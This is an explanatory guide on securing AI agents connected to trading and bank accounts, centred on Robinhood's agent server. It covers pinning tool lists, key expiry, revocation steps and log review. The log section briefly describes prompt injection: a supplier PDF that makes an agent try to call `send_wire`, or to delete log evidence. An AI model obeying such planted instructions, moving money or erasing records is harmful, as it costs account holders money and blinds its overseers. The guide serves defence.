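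Robinhood's server for outside agents has changed since its launch. Robinhood (2026) opened it on 27 May 2026 for stocks only and announced that options, crypto, event contracts and futures would follow. Robinhood listed ten tools in June. PolicyLayer's catalogue entry *Robinhood Agentic Trading*, dated 19 June, counts twelve. The two extra tools are probably `add_to_watchlist` and `update_watchlist`, which change a customer's lists of stocks to follow and aren't among Robinhood's ten.

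By late July, according to The Information, agents could also trade options and use more kinds of data, including technical indicators and tax lots. Crypto trading followed in the summer, and Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* quotes Robinhood's announcement that it "is rolling out now to eligible users". In September, Robinhood added in-app agents, which can connect to outside data and specialized tools through its Agent Apps.

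In November, the comparison site Finder listed stocks, options and crypto as available to agents. Agents could not place orders that combine several options, and they could not transfer, stake or lend crypto. Futures and event contracts were still unavailable.

Published tool lists go out of date quickly. PolicyLayer's *Robinhood Agentic Trading MCP server*, last modified on 5 August, still lists twelve tools, although agents could already trade options by then. Customers who want the current tool names have to request the list from the server.

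These changes matter to a customer who deposited $2,000 in May, even if the agent still can't withdraw anything. A diversified set of shares rarely loses all its value in a week, but an option can expire worthless in that time. Crypto trades around the clock, so the agent can also lose money while the customer is asleep. The most it can lose on assets bought with the deposited cash is still $2,000, but a customer who accepted that limit because a total loss seemed unlikely has reason to reconsider.

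Some new features don't change existing access. OpenAI also offers Experian credit reports in ChatGPT's Finances, but users have to connect them separately, so linking a bank account doesn't share a credit report. Crypto at Robinhood likewise requires a linked crypto account, according to Finder, so an agent can't access crypto unless the customer links one, regardless of which tools are listed for the agent.

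Controls can also differ between customers. Finder reports that Robinhood is still rolling out trade approvals for outside agents, and some customers don't have them yet. A customer who relies on approvals should ask the agent to place a very small order and see whether Robinhood requests approval first.

### Pinning the tool list

The firm can prevent some of this decay by pinning the tool list, which means recording the approved tools and ignoring everything else. The record should include each tool's description and inputs as well as its name, because a provider could add an input to an approved tool:

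```python
def approved_tools(server_tools):
    # fingerprint() hashes the name, description and inputs
    offered = {t["name"]: fingerprint(t) for t in server_tools}
    if offered != PINNED:
        alert_developer(offered)
    return [t for t in server_tools
            if PINNED.get(t["name"]) == offered[t["name"]]]
```

The application runs `approved_tools` each time it fetches the server's tool list. If the server adds a tool or changes an approved one, the agent doesn't receive that tool, and the developer gets an alert. The application must also refuse calls to any tool that `approved_tools` didn't return, in case the model uses a tool name it found in a document.

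This can interrupt work. If a provider corrects a spelling mistake in a description, the fingerprint changes and the agent loses the tool until the developer approves the new version. For a tool that only reads quotes, the developer might choose to be alerted but leave the tool available. For a tool that moves money, blocking is safer because an unreviewed change could do much more harm than an interruption.

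Lists of forbidden tools don't give the same protection. PolicyLayer sells a gateway that checks calls between an agent and a server, and its suggested rules for Robinhood block `place_equity_order` by name. Such a rule doesn't cover options or crypto orders. A customer who wants no trading at all should check how the gateway handles tools that no rule covers, and set it to refuse calls to them.

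A fingerprint also can't detect a change in the code behind a tool. If an order tool accepts any ticker symbol, the provider could start accepting crypto symbols without changing the tool's definition. That is one reason to repeat the direct tests.

Expiry dates disable keys that people forget to revoke. A key created for debugging can expire the same evening, and the agents' regular keys can expire after 90 days. The developer needs a reminder a week before a regular key expires, because if it expires on a payment day, somebody may replace it with one that has full permissions and no expiry date.

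For this firm, a monthly review could take half an hour. The bookkeeper lists the keys, users and stored payees at the bank, and the connectors in the agent's application, and asks about any she doesn't recognize. The developer repeats the whole test table every three months. He also repeats it whenever he updates the wrapper, somebody reconnects an account, or the bank announces new operations. When the agent's model changes, he only has to repeat the tests that go through the agent.

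### Revoking access

If something goes wrong, the firm has to be able to stop the agent quickly. Disconnecting it in the application is the easiest step, and Robinhood customers can do it with one tap, according to Finder. But it may leave a valid credential behind, and it does nothing about orders the agent has already placed. A fuller procedure for the firm would be:

1. Cancel the agent's key or token at the bank. Then use it for a harmless request, such as reading the balance, and confirm that the bank rejects it. An access token may keep working until it expires even after the customer has withdrawn consent.
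2. Disconnect the agent in the application and stop its scheduled runs.
3. Look for anything the agent, or somebody using its key, could have created, such as a second key, a new payee or a link to an outside account.
4. Cancel open orders, scheduled payments and direct-debit mandates one by one, and delete drafts that are waiting for the manager.
5. Ask every company that received account data to delete it.

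People are likely to forget the fourth step. If the agent has scheduled a payment for next Friday, the bank already has the instruction and can send the money without the agent's key. Trading orders have the same problem. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing its in-app agent before release, warns that disabling the agent stops new instructions but doesn't cancel orders Robinhood has already received. In the test version, the agent's automations could run as often as once a minute and, with trade approvals off, could keep trading until the user paused or deleted them. The terms for customers may differ, but anyone disconnecting a trading agent should check for open orders.

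Closing the account is too slow for an emergency. Robinhood, for example, requires customers to first close or transfer all positions, withdraw any remaining cash and wait for pending activity to finish (*Deactivate an account*). Cancelling the orders and moving the cash out of the agent's account limits the loss much sooner.

Deleting data takes longer than cancelling a key and is less certain. When a user disconnects a bank account from ChatGPT, Plaid deletes its data for that connection and OpenAI deletes the synced copy, both within 30 days. The user has to delete financial memories and old conversations separately. Her connection to Experian and any connections she made to other apps through Plaid stay active until she removes them.

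If a thief copies a transaction list, the firm cannot undo the theft, but it can warn the bookkeeper to expect convincing forged invoices. If the data included the full account number, the firm can also ask the bank to block direct debits or issue a new number.

### Signs of failure in the logs

The most useful check compares the bank's record of API requests with the wrapper's own log. Each request the bank received with the agent's key should have a matching entry in the wrapper's log. A request without one means somebody used the key outside the wrapper, which is a serious failure even if the request only read a balance. Some banks don't show customers a full list of requests, but many providers at least show when a key was last used. If the reconciliation key was active on a Sunday night when no run took place, the firm should cancel it and investigate.

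Other entries also show that a restriction has failed:

- The bank carried out an operation that the agent's job doesn't need.
- A payment has no approved invoice, or its amount differs from the approved one.
- A new payee, key or user appears that nobody at the firm created.
- The application ran a tool that isn't on the pinned list.
- A cancelled key still returned data.

A refused call means the restriction worked, but it may also reveal an attack. If the reconciliation agent tries to call `send_wire` 30 times just after it opens a supplier's PDF, the PDF probably contains an instruction to do so. The developer can only make that connection if the log records which documents the agent read, along with the time, tool, inputs and result of each call. The log should identify the key by a label and never contain the key itself.

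The wrapper has to write the log somewhere the agent can't edit, or an injected instruction could make the agent delete the evidence. The agent's own summary of its actions can't replace the log, because the same mistake or attack that caused a payment can also affect the summary.

Robinhood notifies customers of every trade, and its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, according to Finder. A customer who finds a trade she didn't want should contact support directly. In its agreement for employee testers, Robinhood warns that the agent doesn't record or pass on complaints typed into its chat.
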